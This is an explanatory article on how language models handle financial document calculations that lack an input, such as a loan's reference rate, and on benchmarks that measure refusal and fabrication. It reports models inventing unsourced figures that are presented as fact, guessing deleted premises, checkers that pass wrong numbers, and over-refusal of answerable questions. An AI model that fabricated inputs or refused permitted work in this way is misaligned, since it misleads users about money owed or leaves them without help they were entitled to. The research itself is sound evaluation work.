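# Evaluating language models on document calculations with missing inputs: refusal and fabrication

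## Calculations that need figures the document does not contain

Contracts, tariffs and tax rules often explain how to calculate an amount without including every figure the calculation needs. For example, a loan agreement may set interest at a market rate plus a fixed margin without stating the market rate, which changes daily. When people give a language model such a document and ask what they owe, the model may ask for the missing figure, or it may invent one and return a precise sum that looks no different from a correct one. Researchers want to know how often models invent figures, and whether a model that avoids doing so can still do the calculation when it has everything it needs.

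### A loan with one number missing

Suppose a company borrows $10,000,000 for 90 days. Under the agreement it pays a reference rate S plus a margin of 2.75%. If S drops below 0.50%, the lender uses 0.50% instead (a floor), and a year counts as 360 days. The interest is

$10,000,000 × (max(S, 0.50%) + 2.75%) × 90/360

where max(S, 0.50%) means the larger of the two rates. S is not in the agreement. If S is 4.30%, the yearly rate comes to 7.05% and the interest to $176,250. If S is 3.60%, the yearly rate is 6.35% and the interest $158,750. Either value could pass for a current one: YCharts' *Secured Overnight Financing Rate (I:SOFR)*, a page on a financial data site, put a widely used US reference rate at 3.65%, against 4.34% a year earlier. Above the floor, each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) in S moves the interest by $250.

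Even if S is unknown, the company owes at least $81,250, because the floor keeps the yearly rate from falling below 3.25%. The agreement does not cap S, so it sets no maximum amount.

The principal, the margin, the floor and the day-count rule are document terms, which are rules, rates, formulas or amounts that appear in the document. S is an external input, a value that the calculation needs but the document lacks. A missing-input question requires document terms and at least one external input that the model does not have. Its complete twin is the same question about the same agreement with "S is 4.30%" added, and the only correct answer to the twin is $176,250.

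The fully specified twin is useful because models make mistakes even when no input is missing. For *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,800 questions from real credit card agreements. On average, a question needs one value from the agreement and two from the cardholder, which the question supplies. The best of eleven models came within 5% of the right answer about 79% of the time. The team read 50 wrong answers from one strong model and found that it had applied the wrong formula or contract rule in 35 of them. A model can therefore reach a wrong total by misreading a clause, without inventing any input.

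### Neighbouring questions that test something else

"What is the margin?" is a lookup. The answer, 2.75%, stands in the agreement, and a model only has to find it.

The loan agreement contains nothing about who audits the borrower. Many tests of unanswerable questions use questions like this, where the text gives a model nothing to work from. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline when a text does not support an answer. In one example, the text gives a purchase price only as an undisclosed sum, and the question asks how much the purchase cost. The model should decline, and it can add little because the text has no rule that would help it work out the price. For the borrower's calculation, however, the loan agreement provides nearly everything needed. A model that says only that information is missing leaves out the formula, the minimum and the name of the one figure the borrower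 has to find.

Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction early in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, describing texts that contain "a recipe to derive an answer" rather than the answer itself. In their main example, someone working in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule covers only the first 52 weeks abroad, so the correct response is to ask how long the person has been away. Their dataset has a separate label, "irrelevant", for rule texts unrelated to the question. The answers are yes or no, not sums of money, but as in the loan example, the text gives a rule without a fact needed to apply it.

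In what follows, refusal means declining to give a final figure because an input is missing. Refusal on safety grounds is a different matter, though the vocabulary overlaps. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and groups the reasons for it under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. A missing input belongs to the query, while a request for dangerous help belongs to human values. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test built by removing premises from finance exam questions, also separates underspecified questions from harmful ones. A missing input is easy to confuse with a gap in the model's knowledge, because a model may refuse when its confidence is low. But confidence is a poor guide here, since a model can assign high probability to a loan rate it saw often in training even when the question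 can't be answered from the information provided.

### Five kinds of external input

Some missing inputs are public figures that depend on the date. The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) measures what it costs to borrow cash overnight against US Treasury securities, and the New York Fed publishes it each business day at about 8 a.m., according to its *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*. EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026) gave 4.02% for 1 December 2026 and 4.03% for the day before. With SOFR as S, the loan interest would be $169,250 at 4.02% and $169,500 at 4.03%. An older figure can cause a larger error. The 30-day average was about 3.64% on 14 May 2026, according to *30-Day Average SOFR (SOFR30DAYAVG)* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. A model that had learned that rate and applied it in December would understate the interest by roughly $9,500.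 Even a recent copy can be wrong, since the publisher may revise a rate after another site has retrieved it. For that reason, the Office of Financial Research's *Federal Reserve Bank of New York Reference Rates* advises parties to a contract to take the rate directly from the New York Fed.

Other inputs are private to the user. A royalty agreement may fix a payment per copy, but only the publisher knows how many copies it sold. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian mutual funds, calculates that an investor selling a debt-fund holding would receive Rs. 552,835 with no tax withheld, but Rs. 536,350 if the investor lives outside India, because tax is then deducted before payment. The fund's records do not show where the investor lives. A private input can also determine the margin on a corporate loan. Under a Shutterstock credit agreement,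 the margin over a SOFR-linked rate ranges from 1.375% to 1.750%, depending on the company's net leverage ratio. A model given the agreement but not the company's accounts would lack both that ratio and the current SOFR-linked rate.

A missing input may also be in another document. The *First Amendment to Credit Agreement*, a contract in the Law Insider collection, requires signed copies of a separate fee letter dated 15 August 2025. Someone who uploads only the amendment and asks for the total fees has left out the document most likely to contain them. Somebody in the transaction has the figure, but a public search may not find it.

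Some missing values cannot be known yet, such as rent that rises with next year's price index or floating-rate interest for a loan period that starts next spring. According to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, the US central bank kept its target range at 3.75% to 4% in October 2026, while many economists expected a rise in December. EconoTimes later reported that market prices implied a 59.5% chance of a rise in January 2027. Such odds can justify calculating the interest at two or three possible rates, but they don't determine the actual rate, which a model could not find even with perfect access to the internet.

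In the last kind, the missing item is a choice between readings, and every candidate number may be available. Yadav and colleagues give the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" The fund comes in two plans with the same portfolio and different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a gap of about Rs. 29,300 on an investment of Rs. 1 million. Both figures are correct, but the question does not specify the plan. A loan agreement that names only "SOFR" can create the same problem, because the New York Fed publishes compounded averages over 30, 90 and 180 days in its *SOFR Averages and Index Data*, as well as the overnight rate. The agreement can avoid this by specifying the rate's publisher, its term and the day on which the parties read it.

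These kinds can overlap in one question. Depending on the kind, getting the missing figure would require searching for the dated rate, asking the user, requesting the fee letter, or waiting.

### Names for the responses

The table shows the main responses to a missing-input question, with "How much interest does the company owe?" as the example. The last row uses the complete twin, the version with no inputs missing, because over-refusal can occur only there.

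| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to give a final figure because an input is missing | "The interest depends on S, which is not in the agreement." |
| Bare refusal | A refusal that neither names the missing input nor reports the terms the document does contain | "There is not enough information to answer." |
| Conditional answer | The formula, or results for stated values of the input, with no claim to know it | "$176,250 if S is 4.30%; $158,750 if S is 3.60%." |
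| Labelled assumption | A value that the model supplies and openly marks as assumed | "Assuming S is 4.30%, the interest is $176,250." |
| Fabrication | A final figure presented as fact when it rests on a value that no available source supports | "S is currently 4.30%, so the interest is $176,250." |
| Silent default | A form of fabrication: a customary or remembered value that the model uses without saying so | "The interest is $176,250." |
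| Over-refusal | Declining when every needed input is available | "I cannot calculate this," after the user has supplied S. |

The sum of $176,250 appears in four of the rows, so the number alone does not show which response a model gave. The responses differ in how the model presents the 4.30% used to calculate the sum. A model that had no source for that figure fabricated the answer, even if S later turns out to be 4.30%.

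Invented values can look plausible. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists failures that include a closing share price of 18.40 that appears nowhere in the data and a company's missing earnings replaced by zero. Replacing a missing value with zero is especially problematic in the loan calculation because it triggers the floor and produces $81,250. That figure is the correct minimum, but it is a fabrication if the model presents it as the interest due.

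### Why an invented input is hard to spot

In a fuller version of the fabricated reply, the margin is 2.75%, the floor does not apply, S is 4.30%, the yearly rate is 7.05%, and interest for 90 days on a 360-day year is $176,250. A careful reader can confirm the margin, floor and day count against the agreement, and recomputing the product also gives $176,250. Only the 4.30% has no source, and it appears among figures that do. If S was actually 3.60%, the reply overstates the interest by $17,500 but still passes both checks.

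In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to school mathematics problems. Told that a man named Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that the problem held no financial information and that nobody could determine the total in dollars. Told instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment. Across four models, adding a usable statement lowered the rate of flagging the question as unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. As Madiraju acknowledges, the person asking had supplied the price, so calculating with it was a fair reading of the request. The experiment therefore does not show models inventing prices, but it does suggest that they are less likely to check where a number came from once a usable one is present, whatever its source.

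The difficulty extends to judges, which are language models that grade another model's responses. Madiraju gave judges worked solutions containing an invented but plausible fact and asked whether the answer followed. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of these solutions, compared with 2.0% of intact ones. The three smaller judges flagged between 0.7% and 21.3% of the solutions with an invented fact. A judge asked whether an answer follows is checking the reasoning, and the reasoning in the loan reply is sound.

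Software checks can miss the problem for a similar reason. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built a financial assistant whose validator confirms that the numbers in an answer match the system's own computed notes. Asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the assistant presented sample figures from AMD, a rival chipmaker, as NVIDIA's, and the answer passed. In a separate test, the team corrupted one figure in the evidence that the model read. Checking against the corrupted evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking against the original passage caught 77%. For a missing-input question, the original document cannot be used to check S because it does not contain S. The checker needs the published rate for the right day, or at least a record of where the model got its value.

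## What a good response looks like

Checking the clauses and the arithmetic may not reveal that a value of S was invented, so the borrower depends on the reply to show where S came from. The reply should also be useful, because the agreement specifies every part of the calculation except one rate.

### Six replies to the borrower

A conditional answer could read, "The interest is $68,750 plus $250 for each basis point of S, and at least $81,250. S is not in the agreement." The $68,750 comes from the margin, and the $81,250 minimum comes from the floor. Once they know S, the borrower can work out the total on a phone calculator, and the answer is correct whatever S turns out to be.

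Asking "What value of S applies to this interest period?" works well if the borrower has a rate notice from the lender. But a response that only asks this question omits the formula and the minimum, which the model could have given immediately. The wording also matters, because someone asked "What is the interest rate?" may reply 7.05%, the total rate on an invoice. If the model then adds the margin again, it gets 9.80% and $245,000.

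A labelled assumption, such as "Assuming S is 4.30%, the interest is $176,250", suits a draft budget. The reply should give a reason for choosing 4.30%, since a reader may mistake such a precise rate for the current one. The assumption is also easily lost when someone copies only the $176,250 into an email.

A refusal that says only "There is not enough information to answer" is true, and nobody loses money by believing it, but the borrower doesn't learn from it that a single number would settle the question.

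A model might also offer a remembered rate with its date: "The 30-day average of SOFR was about 3.64% on 14 May 2026. At that rate the interest would be $159,750." The date lets the borrower see how old the figure is and look it up. But the model is relying on memory rather than a source, and the agreement may use a different version of SOFR. The reply is acceptable as a labelled assumption if the model adds that it is recalling the rate and has not confirmed it for this loan period. If the model presents $159,750 as the interest due, the reply is a fabrication even though it includes the date.

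The worst reply is "The interest is $176,250", with no source for S, because it gives the borrower no reason to check it.

The best reply gives the conditional answer, with the formula and the minimum, and asks for S. A labelled assumption or a dated rate can supplement that reply but is a weak substitute for it. A bare refusal is less helpful than any of these, but it is better than an unsupported figure because it wastes the borrower's time rather than their money.

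### Follow-up questions and answers with conditions

Research on written rules has studied both asking for a missing fact and attaching conditions to an answer. In ShARC, a 2018 dataset by Saeidi and colleagues, the system asks a follow-up question when a fact is missing, as in the example of a person working in Canada.

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2022) took a different approach in *ConditionalQA*, a reading-comprehension dataset in which answers include the conditions under which they apply. A conditional answer to the person in Canada would be "Yes, for the first 52 weeks abroad", which doesn't require a second exchange.

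Such conditions are easy to list when the answer is yes or no. S can take hundreds of values, so the response has to give a formula instead. Because of the floor, it can also state that the interest is $81,250 if S is 0.50% or lower.

### An order of preference

Yadav and colleagues rank the possible responses to underspecified questions about Indian mutual funds. If the assistant knows the investor's circumstances, it should answer for those. Otherwise, it should state the basis it used for its answer and name the alternatives that would change the result. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data cannot provide one. When the answer depends on the investor, the assistant should gather the facts first and then apply the current rule.

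Asking ranks low because a response that covers the possible cases saves the user another exchange. An investor who sees the labelled returns of both the Direct and the Regular plan can pick the right figure, and a borrower can use the loan formula with any value of S. The ranking fits a missing market rate less well, because the fund question has two known candidates, while the rate in the loan question may not be available to the model at all. A rate recalled from training could be treated as a "basis", but the ranking allows this only if the response discloses its use.

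Yadav and colleagues pair the ranking with a materiality rule. They score a gap in the question only if filling it differently would move the answer beyond a set tolerance. The tolerance is 5% for fund returns (and at least half a percentage point), 0.5% for the cash an investor receives from a sale, and 8% for tax. For one fund, lump-sum and monthly investing gave nearly the same return, so they did not count it as a failure when a response didn't address that point.

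For the loan, with S at 4.30%, a 5% tolerance allows an error of about $8,800, or 35 basis points in S. A 0.5% tolerance allows about $880, or less than 4 basis points. A one-day move of $250 in the interest is within both tolerances, but the error of roughly $9,500 from using May's average SOFR in December exceeds both.

The tolerance has to fit the purpose. A treasurer can ignore a $250 difference when drafting a budget but not when paying the lender. The two plans of the HDFC fund differ by 0.75 percentage points, which only just exceeds the tolerance of 0.74, so the choice of plan counts. The document can also make an exact input unnecessary. If S is known only to be below 0.50%, the floor applies whatever its value, so $81,250 is a complete answer.

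### When to ask and when to decline

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, propose that a model's response should depend on how many valid answers it can give. Their example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows both should ask which film the user means. A model that knows only one should give that answer, and a model that knows neither should abstain.

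This rule works for choosing between readings of a question, but it works badly when a rate is missing. Tang and colleagues left "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" out of their curated set of ambiguous questions, because it has one answer and adding a year changes the question. The interest for a given loan period likewise has one answer. Results at 3.60% and 4.30% differ because the interest depends on a rate the model lacks, not because the question has two readings. The rule would require a model with no valid answer to abstain, even if the borrower had the rate on a notice and could have supplied it in seconds.

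A model may also treat an invalid answer as valid. To estimate which answers a model can give, Tang and colleagues have it propose answers and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers each new question ten times, and an answer counts if it appears at least six times. They acknowledge that a model can repeat the same factual error. A model that gives 4.30% every time would pass even if that is not the current rate.

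Tang and colleagues used a better test for missing inputs, though only as a baseline prompt. Under that prompt, the model should ask the user a question when the user can resolve the gap "without needing to know the factual answer themselves", and abstain when the question is clear but the model does not know the answer. The wording concerns what the user intends, but a small extension would also cover facts the user has, such as the number of copies a publisher has sold. Tang and colleagues tested these policies on general-knowledge questions, so the policies offer a way to reason about calculations but no evidence that they work for them.

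The table combines this test with the ranking by Yadav and colleagues and applies both to the five kinds of external input.

| Missing input | Can the user settle it? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure for a date, such as SOFR | Often, by looking it up | The formula and the minimum, with the publisher and date to look for |
| Private fact, such as copies sold | Yes | A question, along with the payment per copy |
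| Figure in another document, such as a fee letter | Yes, by supplying the document | The fees that the contract does contain, and the name of the missing letter |
| Future value, such as next spring's rate | No | Results at several stated rates, with no final figure |
| Choice between readings, such as the fund plan | Yes | Both results, with labels |

When a missing private fact can affect the answer in only a few ways, the model can report the range of possible answers and ask for the fact in the same reply. Under the Shutterstock agreement, for example, the unknown leverage ratio can change the interest on $10 million for 90 days by at most $9,375.

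If a model adds up the fees in the contract but not those in the fee letter, the partial total looks like the total the user asked for. The reply should state the exclusion next to the number, for example "$40,000, excluding the fees in the letter of 15 August 2025".

### Assumptions in a spreadsheet

People who build financial spreadsheets have conventions for marking assumed values. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) turned such conventions into 129 grading criteria in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. A good workbook collects its key assumptions in one place, keeps inputs separate from calculations and has no numbers typed directly into formulas. If the timing of a deal matters, the model calculates every period from one labelled date. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can then change one cell and see the effect throughout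 the workbook.

Poor labelling can be expensive. Poeltl and colleagues note that Barclays bought 179 more assets than it intended from Lehman Brothers in 2008 because a spreadsheet was unclear. But their benchmark supplies the assumptions for each task, so it tests whether a model organises assumed values properly, not whether it flags a missing value.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific guidance on missing values. It describes a system that improves a working model and its grader by rewriting their prompts in turn. A language-model agent wrote the resulting prompts after reading the results of earlier attempts, so they are not a professional standard. One of them is for building workbooks in GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Under this prompt, a model that lacks an input should put a placeholder in a labelled cell and make later formulas refer to that cell.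 It should also disclose the assumption in both the workbook and its reply.

The same prompt contains a warning about placeholders that "masquerade as a real result". If a model leaves an unknown unit cost at zero, the total cost of a programme may read $0, which looks like a finding. Under the prompt, the model should leave the total blank or mark it as unavailable until someone supplies the source.

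The loan shows why the total needs its own safeguard. Suppose a model leaves the cell for S empty, or types "pending" there. Excel's MAX function ignores empty cells and text in the cells it refers to, so comparing S with the floor returns 0.50%. The sheet then displays interest of $81,250, without an error message and with a clearly labelled gap a few rows above. To prevent this, the formula for the total has to check that S is a number:

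=IF(ISNUMBER(RefRate), Principal\*(MAX(RefRate,FloorRate)+Margin)\*Days/YearDays, "N/A pending S")

A separate cell can show $81,250 under the label "minimum interest".

Gao and colleagues did not measure the effect of the placeholder advice separately. The models DUET trained for GDPval won about 52% of comparisons with human experts' workbooks, but that result reflects everything in their prompts.

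### Whether the model may use outside knowledge

Researchers and developers disagree about whether a model should ever replace a missing input with a value from outside the document. The prompts DUET produced include both positions. For GDPval workbooks, the model may use only values from the request or from data it has read in the workbook, including delivery times and proper names as well as sums of money. For financial research with web search, the model should first try to retrieve the figure. If that fails, it may omit the figure or give an estimate from general knowledge, provided it labels the estimate as unverified and does not cite a page it could not read.

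The case for a document-only rule is that a reviewer can trace every number. A lawyer can find the margin, the floor and the day count in the agreement, and can treat any other rate in the reply as an error without having to judge whether the model's recall was good enough.

One argument for allowing outside knowledge is that a document-only reply can leave the borrower searching for a public rate that the model could have supplied, with its date and publisher, in one more sentence. Another is that a strict ban is hard to apply literally. If an agreement charges interest for January, the model has to use the fact that January has 31 days, and no one would call that a fabrication.

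Limiting outside knowledge to stable facts, as its defenders might propose, is difficult because a model cannot always tell which facts are stable. India taxed long-term gains on shares at 10% above an exemption of Rs. 100,000 until July 2024, when the rate rose to 12.5% and the exemption to Rs. 125,000. For one sale that Yadav and colleagues worked out, the tax is Rs. 26,145 under the current rule and Rs. 23,516 under the old one. A model trained before the change could confidently state the old rate, which was correct when the model was trained.

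A reply can satisfy much of both positions by giving the formula and the minimum from the agreement, then adding the dated rate in a separate sentence that a strict reader can ignore. It is still disputed whether hurried readers will use the number without reading the label. Yadav and colleagues found that their models often listed two labelled returns, but did not test the related question of whether readers act on the first one.

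The document-only rule is better for audits, contract disputes and payment notices, where someone must defend each figure and can get the official rate. Outside knowledge is more useful for budgets, loan comparisons and rough invoice checks, where an approximate figure with a date is better than none. If the model has a search tool, it can retrieve the rate and cite the page, so the value is no longer missing.

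### How the instruction changes the right answer

The right answer to the same question about the same loan can depend on the user's or developer's instructions. If the instruction is "Use only the attached agreement", the model should give the formula and the minimum, and adding even a correct SOFR figure would break the instruction. If the user asks it to "Estimate the interest for our budget and state your assumptions", the model should give an estimate with its assumptions labelled, because the formula alone doesn't finish the job.

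Some prompts don't allow the model to ask for clarification. Under Microsoft's prompt for its Finance Agent Benchmark, which Gao and colleagues reproduce, the model must instead make reasonable assumptions and state the material ones, so it could answer the loan question with $176,250 "assuming S is 4.30%". The GDPval prompt forbids both questions and outside values, so the model should mark the total as pending.

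Other DUET prompts are less strict. In customer service, the model should check an unverified condition or "state the conclusion conditionally rather than assuming it". For small spreadsheet edits, it may ask only if the request is ambiguous and has no reasonable default, and it should do the clear part of the work first. The spreadsheet instructions suit the loan case well, as long as a remembered interest rate doesn't count as a reasonable default.

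An assumption that the instructions permit may still have no evidence behind it. To create a deliberately bad starting prompt, Gao and colleagues had a model reverse Microsoft's guidance. The reversed prompt told the assistant to speculate where evidence was limited, omit references and never state its assumptions. Before any improvement, it scored 91.1% on the finance benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the original. The benchmark's judge scored seven qualities, including groundedness and citations, but had no separate score for disclosing assumptions. Under such a rubric, a model can lose very few points for hiding where its numbers came from.

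## Building the test questions

A test for invented inputs needs questions that really are missing an input, but it is easy to write one that can still be answered. A rate deleted from one clause may still appear in a schedule, the model may have memorized the deleted figure, or the missing input may not affect the answer. Researchers have made unanswerable questions by deleting a premise from an answerable question, by rewriting a text according to fixed rules, and by using gaps already present in documents.

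### Deleting a premise

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, edited school arithmetic problems until they no longer had a single answer. Their dataset, UMWP, has 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable problems. Two annotators made the edits, and the team kept an edited problem only if three volunteers all judged it unanswerable. The annotators used eight strategies:

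| Edit | Before | After | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting key information | A 5-kilometer race | A race | A rule without its input |
| Range | 20 white pebbles | More than 20 white pebbles | A minimum |
| Summation | Sold 108 cakes and 44 pastries | Sold 108 cakes and pastries in total | A range of answers |
| Negation | Each player had 6 lives | Each player did not have 6 lives | An unknown number |
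| Changing the subject | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? | No facts about Johnson |
| Contradiction | Three consecutive even numbers add up to 246 | "One consecutive even number" is 247 | No consistent reading |
| Unrealistic condition | A machine fills 30 cans every 30 minutes | Every 0 minutes | An impossible machine |
| Deleting the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | How? | Nothing to answer |

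The race problem is the most similar to the loan problem. Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for her first kilometer and double the amount for each further one, so a 5-kilometer race raises $310. If the problem omits the length, a helpful reply would give the formula for a race of n kilometers, $10 × (2^n − 1). The range edit gives a lower bound, as the loan's floor does. If Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones, she has more than 30 in all. By contrast, the problem about a machine that fills cans every 0 minutes tests whether a model notices an impossible value, which a borrower's question rarely contains.

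Deleting one phrase from a problem gives tight control, since the two versions are otherwise the same. But the edited problem may still have an answer. In one example that Sun and colleagues list as a hallucination, Molly gets a bike on her thirteenth birthday and rides 3 miles a day until she turns 16. A model answered 3,285 miles. Three years have 1,095 or 1,096 days, depending on leap years, so the true answer is 3,285 or 3,288 miles. The missing fact changes the total by less than 0.1%, and most people would accept the model's answer.

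Dai and colleagues used deletion on harder material, the finance and accounting exam questions of RealFin. The set has 2,020 questions in English and Chinese, of which 1,178 are complete and 842 have a premise removed. The annotators removed four types of condition:

- the economic background, such as the interest-rate regime;
- the method that links the inputs to the result, such as a valuation model or a depreciation rule;
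- limits set by a contract, such as loan covenants or which creditors get paid first;
- the governing standard, such as which accounting rules apply.

Many of the inputs missing from RealFin questions are rules rather than figures, so a question may supply the numbers but not the rule. In the borrower's case, only a number is missing. A model could be good at spotting one kind of gap and poor at the other.

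The dataset's definition of a valid deletion is still useful for loan questions. The remaining facts must be consistent with each other, and there must be at least two ways to fill the gap that fit those facts but give different answers. The loan question meets this definition because different values of S above the floor give different amounts of interest.

### Why the old answer cannot stay

After removing a premise, Dai and colleagues kept the original reference answer for scoring. A model that guessed the deleted assumption therefore got the question right.

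One original question says that the yield on a five-year bond will fall by 25 basis points. The revised question leaves out the 25 and asks how far the yield will fall, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and reported a confidence of 85 out of 100, even though the question does not contain enough information to determine the answer. To expose such guesses, the team then replaced the reference answer with "none of the above". The model wrote in its explanation that it could not answer the question, but still chose 20.

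The averages for the five general-purpose models, calculated from the published scores, show the effect:

| Language | Complete questions | Premise removed, old answer kept | Premise removed, "none of the above" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.9% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Chinese | 76.2% | 81.1% | 39.6% |

In the paper's tables, 13 of the 15 models scored higher in English after the deletion than before it on the questions that kept the old answer. This contradicts the abstract, which reports "consistent performance drops" when conditions are absent. The general-purpose models' scores dropped only with "none of the above", except for two models in Chinese.

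Guessing is one explanation for the higher scores. Another is that some revised questions were answerable. In a published example in Chinese, the model has to choose which further fact is needed to calculate a consumption tax. The correct option is whether the processing firm has a sales price for similar goods. This is a good question about a missing input, and it has one right answer, which a model can choose without guessing.

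The fall with "none of the above" also has two possible causes. Models may have been guessing before, or they may avoid "none of the above" as an answer. Dai and colleagues made the replacement only in questions with a missing premise. Making it in the complete questions too would have separated the two causes, because a model that can work out the right answer should pick "none of the above" when that answer is removed, unless it avoids that option.

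Some of the scores also look wrong. In both languages, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B each have the same score, to two decimal places, with the old answer as with "none of the above". Dai and colleagues suggest that these models treat "none of the above" like any other option, but that is unlikely to produce six exact matches, and a copying error would also explain them. On the complete Chinese questions, GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.81% overall, with 84.85% in auditing and below 68% in the other four topics. Those figures are consistent only if more than three-quarters of the questions were about auditing. The drop among general-purpose models appears in all ten comparisons and is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

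A model can correctly choose "none of the above" without identifying what is missing. Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model, chose it in 84.5% of the English questions but identified the missing premise in only 42.5%, the best result among the eight models checked for this. The loan questions should therefore be open-ended. For a question with a missing rate, the reference should describe a good reply, including the formula and the name of the missing input, rather than give the number from the complete version.

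### Rewriting the text by rule

Hand editing is slow, and each annotator has habits that a model could learn to recognise. The *RefusalBench* team instead wrote 176 instructions, which they call levers, for introducing a particular defect into a question or its source text. Language models carried out the instructions. The levers fall into six categories, each with a code that a model should return when it declines:

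| Defect | Example | Reason the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could be an animal or sports gear | Ambiguous |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | Contradictory |
| Missing information | The text does not name the chief executive | Missing information |
| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that does not exist | False premise |
| Wrong level of detail | Average city income, from two people's salaries | Granularity |
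| Opinion or prediction | Which of two paintings is more beautiful, given their sizes | Not a factual question |

Each category has three levels of intensity. At the low level the defect is slight, and a competent model should still answer. It should decline at the medium level and at the high level, where the defects are severe and often logical paradoxes. The low level makes the test harder because a model that declines over any defect loses marks there.

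The same scale could work for the loan. At the low level, an attached notice could give S as "430 basis points" instead of 4.30%, and the model should answer $176,250. At the medium level, there would be no notice. At the high level, the agreement could define S as the yearly rate minus the margin, and the yearly rate as S plus the margin, so neither definition gives a number.

The team started with 100 short factual questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly, so a later failure is unlikely to be due to the difficulty of the original question. Rewriting these produced a set of 1,600 questions. A second set of 1,506, also from 100 originals, uses several documents per question. Several models checked each rewritten question, and the team kept it only if all of them approved. Requiring unanimity was sensible because models passed 91.0% of their own questions from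 the first set but only 82.1% of those by other models, and agreement between some checkers was barely better than chance. A human expert then reviewed 180 questions from each set and passed 93.1% of the first sample and 88.3% of the second.

Missing information was one of the two hardest defects to create, which matters for the loan. A writer can create a contradiction by adding one sentence, but to remove a fact they have to find every place where the text states or implies it.

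On the first set, Claude-4-Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%, counting only refusals made for the right reason. With several documents, the best result was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1, and Claude-4-Sonnet fell to 36.1%. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined on the first set, but it also declined over 60% of those it should have answered. A test therefore needs answerable questions, because GPT-4o would have looked excellent on the unanswerable ones alone. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

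The codes suit the borrower's question less well. "Missing information" covers a market rate, a sales figure known only to a publisher, and fees in a separate letter, but next spring's interest rate could count as a prediction, and the choice between two plans of the same fund is an ambiguity. The five kinds of external input would therefore need at least three codes. Models also used "missing information" as a catch-all, and it made up a quarter of all their responses on the first set. Grading by code alone also gives no credit for the formula or the minimum.

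### Gaps that documents already have

Questions made by deleting premises or rewriting passages may be tidier than the problems people meet in practice. *RefusalBench* acknowledges that its artificial defects may not capture the messiness of real sources. Gaps that already exist in real documents avoid this problem, but they are scarce and harder to control.

For *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) wrote 51 questions about the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat to compare ways of searching a long document. Five of the questions have no answer in the accounts. Some of these rest on a false premise, such as a question about an interest rate when the statement reports only the amounts of interest. This is nearly the loan problem in reverse, because working out a rate from an amount of interest requires the principal and the period.

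Systems answered between none and four of the five unanswerable questions, depending on the search method. A system that wrongly answers two of the five has a rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. Tamang and colleagues say that none of the individual differences is meaningful. One of the two systems that never answered an unanswerable question also declined eight answerable ones.

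Their work is more useful as an example of accidental gaps. When the team converted the accounts from PDF to text, the software put the digits of some interest rates in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so a printed rate of 11.00% became 1100. A model given only the text can't recover the rate with confidence, although anyone with the PDF can read it.

Splitting a document into pieces for a search system can cause a similar loss. The Gujarat accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and they usually name the unit in a heading several lines above the figure. When the team cut the text into simple pieces of about 800 characters, 67.4% of the pieces with figures in table rows did not include the unit. A model that saw only such a piece could be wrong by a factor of 100. A loan agreement could also be split so that the floor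 is in one piece and the margin in another. A test should therefore record the exact text each model received, since an input can be in the document but missing from the prompt.

In *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) collected many questions that their documents happened not to answer. They paid writers to invent about 18,000 documents, such as news stories about fictional towns. Other workers wrote five questions for each document after seeing only an automatic summary, and another group looked for the answers in the full text. That group found no answer to about 20% of the nearly 90,000 questions. Questions written from a summary are a fair imitation of real ones, because people often ask about a contract they have not read closely.

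The drawback is that nobody chose which information would be missing. The dataset marks questions as unanswerable but does not classify what is missing, and the company that hired the workers did not keep the summaries, so tracing why a question could not be answered is hard. Workers were paid the same for marking a question unanswerable as for answering it, which gave them no reason to force an answer but may have tempted some to stop searching early. Most importantly for the loan example, the workers wrote direct questions about a document's content, not calculations that combine its terms with an outside figure.

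Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, also used fictional companies and people, but they created most of their missing-information cases by removing documents. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, each with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, then asked the same questions without the relevant ones. Six more questions used contradictory or incomplete documents, bringing the total to 114. The team also translated the whole set into English.

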